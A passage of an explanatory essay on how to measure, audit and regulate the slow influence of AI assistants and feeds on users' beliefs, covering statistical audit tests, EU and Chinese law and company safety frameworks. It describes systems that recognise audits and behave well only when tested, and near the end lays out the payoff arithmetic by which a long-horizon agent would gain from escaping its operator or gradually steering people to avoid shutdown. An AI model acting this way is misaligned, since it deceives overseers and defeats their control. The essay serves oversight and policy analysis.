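A monitor who followed only the original adults would miss the entire change. Surveying new people each time would reveal it, but the monitor couldn't tell whether individuals had changed their views or younger people had replaced them without also comparing people by year of birth. Neither survey would show that AI was responsible. An archive of assistants' answers would help, because researchers could check whether opinion began to change after the answers did.

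A system's influence is easier to follow in language, because people publish so much of it. In *Delving into LLM-assisted Writing in Biomedical Publications Through Excess Vocabulary* (2025), Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues counted words in more than 15 million research abstracts. They used earlier years to estimate how often each word should have appeared in 2024, then looked for words that appeared more often than that. If a word should appear in 0.1% of abstracts but appears in 2.6%, something new has affected at least 2.5% of them. From the excess of words that language models use especially often, the researchers concluded that authors had used such models on at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024.

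This measures the use of a tool, since the model may have written the words itself. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examined speech instead, and found that speakers in academic talks on YouTube began using words such as "delve" and "meticulous" more often after ChatGPT's release. Some of them may have been reading scripts written with ChatGPT's help. But if people also use these words when they speak freely, they have picked them up from a language model or from one another, which would be a small case of indirect influence.

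Such words are useful partly because they are harmless, so few people have a motive to hide them. Researchers can also track them without access to private conversations. But people can borrow a word without borrowing an opinion, and a word can stop being a reliable sign once people know about it. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" became less common in scientific abstracts soon after researchers pointed it out, while the less conspicuous "significant" kept spreading.

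### Data that could be used to steer people

The most informative record of influence would show what each person believed at the start, what a system told them and what they believed later. The same record would be useful to anyone who wanted to influence people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues showed this when they trained a model to predict which replies would change people's opinions and used it to make a chatbot more persuasive. A monitor's archive, covering millions of people over many years, could be used the same way.

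Data collected for research has also ended up outside research. In 2014, the psychologist Aleksandr Kogan used a personality quiz to collect information about Facebook users, which then reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. There is little evidence that the consultancy used the data to change many votes, but the users had no say in whether it received their information.

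Clio avoids showing researchers individual conversations. Privacy restrictions also led the Claude study to examine each conversation separately, but to find slow steering, Anthropic would have to connect the same person's conversations over months or years. The connected record would be far more sensitive than any single conversation, and removing names would give only limited protection, because people mention their jobs, illnesses and relatives.

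Mitchell and colleagues suggest techniques such as *local differential privacy*, which adds random errors to people's data before it leaves their devices. A simple version uses coins. Each person secretly flips one and answers a yes-or-no question truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Nobody can be sure what her answer means, but researchers can still estimate the true share of people who would say yes:

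true share = 2 × (observed share − 0.25)

The random answers make the estimate less precise. When opinion is evenly divided, researchers need four times as many people to get the same precision, so a holdout group of 78,500 would have to grow to about 314,000.

Asking the same person repeatedly weakens the protection. If someone answers the same question every week with new coin flips, she will say yes about 39 times a year if her true answer is yes, and about 13 times if it is no. Anyone who can see all her answers can work out what she thinks. She could repeat her first randomised answer every week instead, but then the researchers would never learn that she had changed her mind. They could also question different people each week, which protects individuals much better, but then they would have no record of who changed and what the system had told them.

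## Audits of influence: the statistical test and the legal duty

An auditor can also test a feed without knowing anything about real users' beliefs. Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, proposed an audit in which the auditor invents users and estimates from the posts what a reader would come to believe. The auditor compares the posts a platform picks for each invented user with a *baseline feed*, which is what that user would see without the platform's filtering. On Twitter, for example, the baseline could be posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

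American law explains much of this design. Platforms are generally not liable for what their users post, the First Amendment makes it hard to ban legal content, and companies can keep their algorithms secret. Cen and colleagues therefore avoid defining acceptable content, and their auditor runs the platform's algorithm without learning how it works. A user who follows conspiracy theorists could keep seeing conspiracy theories, because her baseline contains them too. The researchers accept this limitation and recommend other rules alongside theirs.

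### From two feeds to a verdict

The auditor invents a set of user profiles, and the platform runs both its usual algorithm and the baseline algorithm for each one. By default, the baseline shows a random sample of content the user has agreed to see, such as posts from friends and from pages they subscribe to. The usual feed can also contain advertisements and suggested posts. The auditor shuffles the two feeds to hide which is which, then estimates the belief a reader would form from each.

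The platform fails if, for any profile,

(θ₁ − θ₂)ᵀ × I × (θ₁ − θ₂) > (2 ÷ m) × χ²ᵣ(1 − α)

θ₁ and θ₂ are the two estimated beliefs, each a list of r numbers, and m is the number of posts in each feed. The *Fisher information*, I, measures how much a single post reveals about the belief, and is larger when the posts in a feed resemble one another. α is the accepted risk of failing a platform when the two feeds do not really differ, and χ²ᵣ(1 − α) is a value from a standard table of the chi-squared distribution with r degrees of freedom. The auditor calculates the left side twice, estimating I from each feed in turn, and can fail the platform on either result.

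Suppose the invented user is interested in investing, and the auditor scores each post for how risky it makes shares sound. If the belief is just the average score, and the scores have the same known standard deviation in both feeds, the rule becomes much simpler, and the platform fails if the two averages differ by more than √(2 × χ² ÷ m) times that standard deviation.

| Posts in each feed | Risk of a false failure, per profile | Largest gap that passes |
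|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1% | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.01% | 1.00 |
| 3,000 | 1% | 0.07 |

An auditor who tests 100 profiles and wants an overall false-failure risk of about 1% has to use the figure in the middle row, which is lenient. Longer feeds make the test much stricter, but even with 133,000 posts in each feed, a platform with a real gap of 0.01 would fail only about half the time.

### What a pass guarantees

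Cen and colleagues call a feed that passes the test *decision-robust*. If the same reader saw the platform's feed in one world and the baseline feed in an otherwise identical world, nobody could confidently tell from her later decisions which feed she had seen, whether she was choosing a restaurant or a president.

The auditor never observes any decisions, so this guarantee depends on a theory of how people read. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2021), which presents an earlier version of the audit, models a "most gullible user" who reads every post closely and believes exactly what the posts imply. People who skim the headlines or have already made up their minds learn less from the same posts. If even the gullible user's decisions would look alike under both feeds, so should everyone else's. This argument relies on a simplified model of decisions. The false-failure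 rate is exact only as the number of posts grows very large, and the test is provably the best available only when the belief is a single number.

Passing the test doesn't show that two feeds have the same effect. With 30 posts and a 1% risk of false failure, a platform that made shares sound riskier by half a standard deviation would pass about 74% of the time on one profile. If the auditor tested ten profiles and the feed leaned the same way for all of them, the platform would fail 95% of the time. But testing ten profiles would also give an innocent platform almost a 10% chance of failing.

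The calculation also leaves out the order of posts, which strongly affects what people click on, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found with Google's search results. A platform would get the same score whether it put its most alarming posts at the top or the bottom.

Cen and colleagues argue that the audit need not cost a platform any revenue. When posts in a feed vary widely, each one reveals less about the underlying belief, so the test allows a larger gap between the feed and the baseline. A platform could therefore keep a profitable slant and pass by mixing in other views, which they consider a benefit. But their proof that the audit costs nothing adds variety to the baseline feed as well. This made sense in Cen and Shah's earlier version, where the platform produced both feeds, but a platform shouldn't be able to choose its own baseline. If the auditor estimates both the average and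 the spread from 30 posts and tests at the 1% level, a gap of more than 0.78 times the baseline's spread fails, however varied the platform's feed is.

Cen and Shah's earlier audit compared what a platform shows two users who differ in only one respect. For example, a regulator might require that medical advice about COVID-19 be similar for left-wing and right-wing users. With an assistant, an auditor could check whether a customer of five years gets more cautious financial advice than a new customer with the same income and savings. This could reveal that the assistant's memory was changing its advice, but it would miss an influence that was the same for everyone, such as one that made all customers equally timid.

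The baseline version is harder to adapt to assistants, because a chatbot has no unfiltered answer to compare with. An auditor could compare against the same assistant with its memory switched off, an older version, or the average answer from several rival assistants. The choice of baseline matters as much here as the choice of reference path did for the savings assistant. Rivals trained for the same goal, for example, may share the same slant.

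### Following the feed over time

Cen and colleagues' test examines one feed at one moment. Huleihel and Refael (2024), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, object that an auditor would have to repeat it endlessly and that an uncooperative platform could comply only while the auditor was testing. Their version follows many users' feeds over a set period. For each user, the auditor also receives a *reference feed*, the one the platform would have chosen if it considered only that user's interests.

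They look at which kind of post follows which. Suppose the chance that the next post is about crime is as follows.

| Current post | Reference feed | Platform's feed |
|---|---|---|
| About crime | 20% | 60% |
| About anything else | 20% | 10% |

Over time, crime makes up 20% of both feeds, so an auditor who compared only the overall shares would find no difference. But the platform shows crime posts in long runs, which may well affect people differently from occasional posts.

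For each kind of current post, the auditor adds up the differences in what comes next. After a crime post, the chance of another one differs by 0.4 and the chance of something else also differs by 0.4, for a total of 0.8. After any other post the total is 0.2. The auditor keeps the larger figure for each user and averages over all users:

V = average over users of the largest total difference

The platform should pass if V is at or below a lower limit and fail if it is at or above a higher one. Given enough data, the test gets these cases right with whatever probability the auditor has chosen, but it may give either answer when V is between the limits. Every kind of post has to appear many times, so rare topics take a long time to audit. Huleihel and Refael concede that an auditor may find it hard to get both feeds for every user.

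The test's designers average over users because they think a test built around the most gullible reader could raise too many false alarms, let anyone interfere by creating fake gullible accounts, and treat slow, natural changes of opinion as violations.

An average can hide serious harm to a few people, though, such as the gullible 2% of simulated users whom Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to target. The largest possible difference for one user is 2. If a platform replaced everything that 2% of its users saw and changed nothing for everyone else, V would be 0.02 × 2 = 0.04, and the platform would pass a test with a lower limit of 0.05. Huleihel and Refael say their method can also test the most affected user. An auditor looking for harm to vulnerable people should report both results.

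### Twenty-five passes in a row

Repeated audits can miss slow change altogether if each one uses the previous year as its baseline. If a regulator lets a system move its users' average opinion by up to 0.05 SD a year, a system that moves it by 0.04 SD each year passes every audit.

| Audit | Change since the last audit | Result | Change since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 SD | Pass | 0.04 SD |
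| 2 | 0.04 SD | Pass | 0.08 SD |
| 10 | 0.04 SD | Pass | 0.40 SD |
| 25 | 0.04 SD | Pass | 1.00 SD |

The system passes 25 yearly audits while opinion moves by one standard deviation, enough to turn an even split into about 84 to 16. If the regulator applied the same limit to the total change since the start, the system would fail its second audit.

A baseline can also move without anyone deciding to move it. People in the trial of X's feed, for example, went on following conservative activists they had found through the algorithm. Anyone who then used their chronological feeds as a baseline would count those activists' posts as the users' own free choice. Huleihel and Refael's reference feed has the same problem, because it serves a user's current interests, which the platform may have helped to create.

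Freezing the baseline causes a different error, because opinions also change for other reasons. Suppose 0.03 SD of the yearly movement would have happened anyway. After 25 years, an auditor with a fixed baseline would blame the system for a shift of 1.0 SD when it had caused only 0.25. It would be better to measure users and a comparison group from the same starting date and limit the accumulated difference between them. Under this rule, the system would exceed a total limit of 0.05 SD in its sixth year. Regulators could also keep a yearly limit to prevent a sudden push before an election. The main difficulty would be keeping a comparison group for 25 years.

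### What European law requires

European law is broader than any statistical test. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the *systemic risks* of their services, including their algorithms, at least once a year. These risks include harm to public debate, elections, public health, minors and users' mental well-being. Article 35 requires the companies to take reasonable measures against them.

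Article 34 is not limited to sudden harm. It covers foreseeable effects as well as actual ones, so the European Commission could ask a platform how ten years of outrage might affect public debate. A gradual change in diet could count as a risk to public health. Growing caution among savers fits the article's list of risks less easily, although it might count under consumer protection.

But the company assesses its own risks, and Article 34 sets no numerical limit and no baseline year. It also requires companies to keep the supporting documents for only three years. An auditor in 2040 who wanted to compare a feed with its 2026 version would depend on published reports and whatever else the company had kept. This is a serious gap for monitoring slow influence, and requiring companies to keep the documents longer would cost fairly little.

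Article 37 requires an independent audit every year. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. After either of the last two, the company has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. Platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024. The auditors had to judge whether the companies met their legal duties, which is different from measuring influence. A company could assess its risks carefully, take reasonable precautions and get a positive opinion while its users' views continued to drift.

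The DSA also gives auditors a possible baseline. Article 38 requires large services that use recommender systems to offer at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling the user. An auditor could use either statistical test to compare the personalised feed with this version. The baseline would be imperfect, since a feed of whatever is most popular can also be slanted.

Under Article 40, researchers vetted by the authorities can request a company's internal data to study systemic risks. Other researchers who meet certain conditions can use data already public on the service. Outside academics who studied Facebook and Instagram in 2020 relied on Meta's consent, whereas vetted researchers now have a legal right to ask for data. They could request the results of a company's own tests, for example, but Article 40 doesn't oblige a company to run a new experiment for them.

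This right has so far led to more disputes and investigations than findings about slow influence. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. If people stop visiting those sites and some close, everyone loses a source of news, including people who never read the summaries. That would be indirect influence, and internal data could help show how it began.

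### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* describes it as the first generative AI service to come under the DSA's strictest rules. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because searching the web is one of the ways it can answer people.

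The Commission's notice gives OpenAI four months, or "by January 2027", to comply with the additional duties. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) gives the end of November, but January is the date in the notice itself. The Commission will supervise ChatGPT together with Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Breaking the rules can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*.

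It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. In an example from The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, an answer about which candidates are standing in a local election should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. The Commission had not published its full decision when the article appeared in early September.

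This boundary matters a great deal for slow influence. ChatGPT may search the web when a saver asks for today's interest rates, but it can answer without searching when she asks whether she should sell her shares. Ten years of such advice would probably do more to make her cautious than any list of interest rates.

Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the rules could still reach her conversation. Article 34 covers a service's "related systems", and the chat function may be one. In its notice, the Commission also claims powers to investigate related systems "where applicable". Even if the chat function doesn't qualify, they think the Commission could examine how the underlying model affects search answers, including its training data and how it ranks sources. But they point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging.

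The Commission could have chosen a different label. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) argued that ChatGPT is a hybrid of a search engine and a platform, partly because of its custom applications and persistent conversations. But platforms are usually not liable for what their users post. The Next Web suggests that if the Commission had called ChatGPT a platform, OpenAI might have argued that it merely hosts the text its model writes.

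The narrower label dissatisfied some lawmakers. Christel Schaldemose, who helped negotiate the DSA in the European Parliament, told Politico that ChatGPT is "much more than a search engine". She worries that the strictest duties don't cover emotional dependency and manipulative design, according to The Next Web. Four-week experiments have already linked heavier chatbot use with dependence, so regulators may be able to act on dependence sooner than on other forms of slow influence.

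Designation could also help investigators find paid influence. OpenAI had announced advertising in ChatGPT across Europe a few weeks earlier, and Vermeulen and Lemoine say the company will have to publish an archive of the advertisements. If a supermarket chain paid ChatGPT to promote its meal kits, researchers could find the campaign in the archive. But the archive would not help them if ChatGPT had learned to recommend the kits because people who cook from them return to ChatGPT more often.

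### American rules and sudden harm

American laws on the most capable AI models focus on catastrophes. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A shift in opinion over 25 years, however large, is not a single incident, so SB 53 does not cover it. The law also doesn't require an outside audit.

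Another Californian bill, AB 1405, deals with auditors more directly. In its 2025 form, it would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct. This could improve audits of any kind, but it wouldn't require anyone to commission an audit of slow influence.

SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI systems. Developers of certified systems would have gained some protection from lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would have given companies a reason to have their systems checked for dangerous faults, but little reason to have them checked for slow influence, because a person whose opinions or eating habits have gradually changed would rarely have an injury to sue over.

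In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press. A company could ask its auditor to examine long-term effects on users, but no court can make it do so. The DSA is therefore the stronger tool for governing slow influence, despite its vague limits, because its list of risks includes harm to public debate and mental health that builds up without any single incident.

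### Who pays the auditor

Under the DSA, a company chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who hopes to keep the contract has a reason not to find too many problems. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001, earned more from Enron for consulting than for auditing.

Article 37 contains some safeguards against this. An auditing firm can't have sold the company other services related to the audit in the previous year, and must agree not to sell any in the following year. It can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. These rules limit the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the company still decides which firm to hire next.

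There is good evidence that a different arrangement works better, although it comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Economists led by Esther Duflo found that these auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The economists randomly chose a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

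A regulator could do much the same for AI, by charging large companies a fee and assigning auditors itself. But checking an auditor's work would be harder. A second inspector can measure a chimney again a few days later, but by then a company may have replaced the model that was audited. The company would have to keep each audited version running, or at least store it, so that others could repeat the test.

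Changing auditors also has a drawback when influence is slow. A new firm may prefer its own methods and start a new baseline, which would hide any earlier shift. The outgoing auditor should hand over the original questions, answers and scoring rules, and the new one should repeat part of the old audit before changing anything.

### What counts as passing

Even an independent auditor needs a standard, but the DSA doesn't specify how large a change in public debate is acceptable, so two honest auditors could examine the same feed and disagree. Statistics alone can't settle the matter, because Cen and colleagues leave open which profiles to test, how strict to be and which beliefs to model. With 30 posts per feed, an auditor could allow a gap of 0.67 or 1.00, depending on the false-failure risk they chose. An auditor who used 3,000 posts would allow a gap of only 0.07.

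A pass can also depend on how little data the auditor collected. A fairer standard would first set the largest acceptable gap, say 0.1, and then require enough data to detect it reliably. For slow influence, it would also have to specify the outcome, the reference path and the starting date. If the auditor published these choices before seeing any results, neither the auditor nor the company could adjust them afterwards to get a pass.

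A regulator could start with narrow standards that are easier to agree on, such as Kanwal and Tran's rule that a system should not add to people's factual errors. Standards for changes in values would take longer, and elected bodies would need some say in them.

Regulators should test the auditors too, much as Anthropic's researchers tested whether teams could find a model's hidden goal. A regulator could build a feed with a known slant, mix it with ordinary feeds and see which firms detect it. An auditor who misses a gap of 0.5 in the test should not certify that a real feed has a gap below 0.1.

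### Systems that can recognise an audit

Some of the statistical audit's advantages also make it easier to cheat. Invented users protect real people's privacy, but they may have unusually tidy histories, so a platform could learn to recognise them. Cen and colleagues also point out that a platform can check in advance whether it will pass for a given set of profiles, which they see as helpful to companies that want to comply. But one that doesn't want to comply could adjust the feeds for those profiles only.

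Auditors can make this harder by keeping the profiles secret, basing some of them on histories donated by real users, and testing at random times. Suppose an auditor makes 12 surprise checks a year, and each check is certain to detect any misbehaviour that day. A platform that misbehaved on half of all days would almost certainly be caught, while one that misbehaved on 5% of days would have a 46% chance of being caught. In practice, a slow push is too small for a single day's check to detect reliably, so auditors would need to combine many checks.

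Not announcing an audit doesn't help if the AI assistant has learned to recognise the test. The auditor can look for this by comparing the assistant's answers during the audit with the company's logs of its answers to similar questions from real users. If the assistant recommends shares to the auditor 50% of the time but to comparable customers only 35%, the audit has not measured what customers receive.

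The auditor needs access to those logs and some assurance that the company hasn't edited them. Under the DSA, the Commission can order a large service to provide access to its databases and algorithms and to explain them. Companies could also deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's log with the regulator, which would reveal later changes without disclosing anyone's conversations. The fingerprint wouldn't prove that the log was complete to begin with, so the auditor would also have to check the log for conversations that volunteers had saved themselves.

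## Legal limits on manipulation and on long-term planning agents

An audit that found a platform was shifting its users' opinions would not by itself show that the platform had broken the law. The DSA mostly requires large services to assess and reduce such risks. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, however, bans some kinds of manipulation by AI systems. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

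The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. A system on the market or in use violates it only if

- it uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique,
- the technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect,
- it does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently, and
- this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

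The AI Act's ban on manipulation applies only if every condition holds and each leads to the next. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain how the Commission interprets these conditions. The Commission wants authorities to read the ban narrowly because the fines are so high. Its guidelines are not binding, so courts may disagree.

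The savings assistant, which gradually made its users more cautious without anyone at the company intending it, is a good test.

### Whether the assistant uses a banned technique

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that the phrase "purposefully manipulative" limits the article to intentional manipulation. The Commission takes the view that the ban also covers a system that picks up manipulative techniques by itself, for example because training on human feedback rewards them. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned in a similar way to encourage harmful urges in gullible users.

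The Commission makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions against significant harm. The savings assistant is a borderline case. Training for retention strengthened its caution, so the caution was not entirely accidental. But cautious advice isn't obviously manipulative, and if each answer was honest and balanced, the case against the company probably fails here.

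A prosecutor could try to base a case on the other two kinds of technique. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques are mostly images too brief to notice and sounds too quiet to hear, but its description also mentions people who remain unaware of how a technique affects their values and opinions. The savers would fit that description, although their case is unlike the examples.

Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information. *Beyond Accuracy* argues that a language model can mislead people without stating anything false, and that the law may not cover this. The guidelines partly address this objection by citing EU consumer law, under which accurate information can be misleading if a company presents it in a way that distorts people's decisions. An assistant that described every stock market crash but never mentioned the recoveries might therefore be deceptive even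 if every sentence was true.

In another of the Commission's examples of deception, a system learns to recognise an evaluation, behaves well until it ends and then resumes its earlier behaviour. The ban may apply to such a system, provided significant harm is reasonably likely.

### Distorted behaviour and impaired decisions

A technique has to have a substantial effect on behaviour. Authorities judge this by considering an average member of the affected group, or specific people if the influence is highly personalised.

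Small shifts across a population fit this test badly. Kalla's eight weeks of covert persuasion moved answers to a policy question by one percentage point. The average effect looks minor, but it could mean that one person in 100 switched to the opposite answer and the other 99 didn't change. An experiment could establish roughly how many people changed without identifying any of them. The article refers to "a group of persons", so evidence about a group might be enough, but the guidelines don't settle how small the average effect can be.

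The law also covers only influence that changes behaviour, but slow influence may change what people want long before they act on it. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, criticised a draft of the Act for this and proposed banning the manipulation of preferences as well. The final article still refers only to behaviour. The Commission counts interference with how people form opinions and beliefs as a kind of impairment, but only if it leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

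For a decision to be informed, the Commission expects people to understand their options, the risks, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. Few savers would know that their assistant tends to make people cautious, which strengthens the case against the company.

The company could reduce its legal risk by telling them. The guidelines treat transparency as one mark of lawful persuasion, though the Act also covers techniques that people know about but can't resist. But disclosure may satisfy a regulator without protecting anyone. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues warned people that a writing assistant was biased, and it still shifted their attitudes.

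### Harm that builds up over time

The harms described in Recital 29, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, include "harms that may be accumulated over time". The Commission adds that psychological harm may build up unnoticed, and that long-lasting or irreversible harm will typically be significant. It gives the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead some to suicidal behaviour.

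*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) makes the same point with social media. Someone who stays on a platform a little longer than intended loses very little, perhaps the time to do a load of laundry, but these losses can add up to years of scrolling. Half an hour a day for 25 years comes to about 4,600 hours, or 285 waking days of 16 hours. According to the paper, significant harm will nevertheless probably be difficult to prove.

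The guidelines make it much harder to count small harms that add up across many people than small harms that add up over time for one person. They list the number of people affected among the things that make harm significant, but they also require the effect on individuals to be "always material and significant in each case". If an assistant's excessive caution costs one saver €30 a month, she loses €9,000 over 25 years, which could well count. But if another assistant leads 100 million people to waste €2 each, no individual has suffered significant harm, even though together they have lost €200 million.

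*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that minor harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society, and therefore tests for effects well below the Act's threshold. It also treats manipulation as wrong whatever the outcome, because manipulation undermines people's ability to reason for themselves. Article 5(1)(a) does not cover this second concern. For example, under the guidelines, a chatbot that secretly uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking is unlikely to cause significant harm and so is not banned.

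The kind of harm also matters. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, which broader harm to society may compound. If a country's political opinions gradually moved in one direction, it might suffer none of these four harms.

The article protects "another person" as well as the user, so indirect harm can count. In the town that switched to meal kits, the greengrocer suffered a significant financial harm when he lost his business, while his former customers lost only the habit of shopping there. If the assistant had used a banned technique on those customers, the greengrocer might, oddly, have a stronger case than they would. He would still have to show that the technique changed their decisions and that those decisions, rather than rent or a new supermarket, closed the shop.

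Proof also depends on whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took precautions. Harm from outside factors that it could neither foresee nor control doesn't count. A company that tracked its users for ten years would have more trouble claiming ignorance than one that never looked, so the rule could discourage monitoring. The standard is objective, which limits this problem, but regulators would do better to require monitoring directly.

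Children have somewhat stronger protection. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and regulators don't have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission mentions long-term effects on children's development, such as weaker social skills. Ordinary loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under this provision, although exploiting it could still violate Article 5(1)(a).

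Article 5 could apply to an app that makes people dependent over several years. It probably would not apply to a small, unintended shift across a whole population, mainly because someone would have to prove both a banned technique and serious harm to individuals.

### The EU's code of practice

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate legal duty to assess *systemic risks*, meaning risks that could affect society at large. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how they can do this. Signing it is voluntary, but the duty also applies to developers that don't sign. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed, while Meta refused.

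CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They must work out how each risk could arise in practice, estimate how likely and severe it is, and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they must reduce it and assess it again. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that they must write risk scenarios, so a regulator could ask for one in which an assistant influences its users over ten years.

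The code is in some ways better suited to slow influence than Article 5 is. Its definition of harmful manipulation covers beliefs as well as behaviour, and refers to large populations and to influence that people can't reasonably detect. The code also doesn't require proof that a particular person was harmed.

But the definition is about strategic distortion, such as a government using a model to target voters. It applies much less well to an assistant that drifts towards caution. The company also decides how much risk is acceptable, within limits the regulator can challenge. The code covers general-purpose models, so a system that only recommends videos falls outside it.

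### What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promise

Companies' own safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous abilities and describe what the company will do when a model reaches them. The companies disagree about whether to include persuasion among these abilities.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four main risks. Its highest risk level for persuasion described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interests. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

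Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and doing so would likely cause severe harm.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but made no commitments about them because it considered the ability too poorly understood. It relies more on how it trains its assistant, Claude. Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should not manipulate people and should be suspicious of any influence it would be uncomfortable disclosing.

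Google DeepMind's threshold is the easiest to hold a company to because it is a level of ability that tests can detect. It would still miss the savings assistant, which nobody is misusing and whose individual effects are all small. Anthropic's rule applies to each conversation, whatever the size of the effect, but Claude can't disclose a drift it can't observe. A long-run limit on how far a product moves its users, like Kanwal and Tran's influence budget, would fill the gap all three approaches leave.

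### Chinese rules for systems that shape opinion

Chinese law imposes duties on AI systems that can influence the public, and regulators don't need to prove manipulation or harm first. Under rules in force since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can shape public opinion or mobilise people must register them with the authorities within ten working days of launch. They must state the algorithm's type and field of use, submit a report assessing it, and carry out a security assessment. The rules also ban algorithms that lead users into addiction, and they require companies to review their algorithms regularly and let users switch off personalised recommendations. In 2023, rules for generative AI extended the registration and assessment duties to chatbots.

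In July 2026, China added rules for AI services that imitate human personality and build emotional relationships with users. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 barred companies from designing such services to control users' psychology, replace their social lives or make them dependent. It required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and a security assessment once a service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. These measures address dependence more directly than Article 5 does, and the user thresholds are far below the DSA's 45 million.

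The same rules help the state control opinion. They require recommendation algorithms to promote "mainstream" values and chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Chinese chatbots commonly refuse to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. If a generation grows up asking these chatbots about history, the government will have influenced what that generation knows, with help from the registration system.

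A democracy could copy the duty to register and assess powerful algorithms without copying the required values, so a register doesn't have to serve censorship. But whoever holds the register knows which companies to pressure, and a later government could add the values. Publishing the assessments and letting courts review the regulator's orders would make both harder, though neither safeguard would stop a government that controlled the courts.

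### The case for banning long-term planners

The laws described so far deal with influence from systems that may have no plan. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argues that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents that plan over a long period far more effectively than humans.

Their argument begins with a hypothetical agent that earns one point a day and acts to maximize its total. At the end of each day, its operator has a 1% chance of switching it off. If the agent escapes the operator's control, it can earn its daily point without interruption, but if it tries and fails, the operator switches it off at once and it gets nothing.

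| How far ahead the agent plans | Expected points if it stays | Points if it escapes | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 9.6 | 10 | 96% |
| 1 year | 97 | 365 | 27% |
| 10 years | 100 | 3,650 | 2.7% |

An agent that plans ten years ahead has enough to gain from escaping that even a poor chance is worth taking, whereas one that plans ten days ahead has almost nothing to gain. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument beyond agents trained on reward, because an agent with almost any long-term goal has a reason to deceive people who might interfere.

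An agent could escape control without breaking out of a data centre, by gradually making its operators trust it or making the public unwilling to live without it. Either would reduce its chance of being switched off. Gradual steering might be the least risky strategy for an agent with a long horizon, which is why the proposed ban is relevant to slow influence.

Developers can't easily test whether a long-term planning agent would take control if it could. Good behaviour in a test reveals little if the agent had no real opportunity to take control, but giving it one is dangerous. A capable agent may also recognise the test or, as Osogami notes, behave harmlessly until a date after its release.

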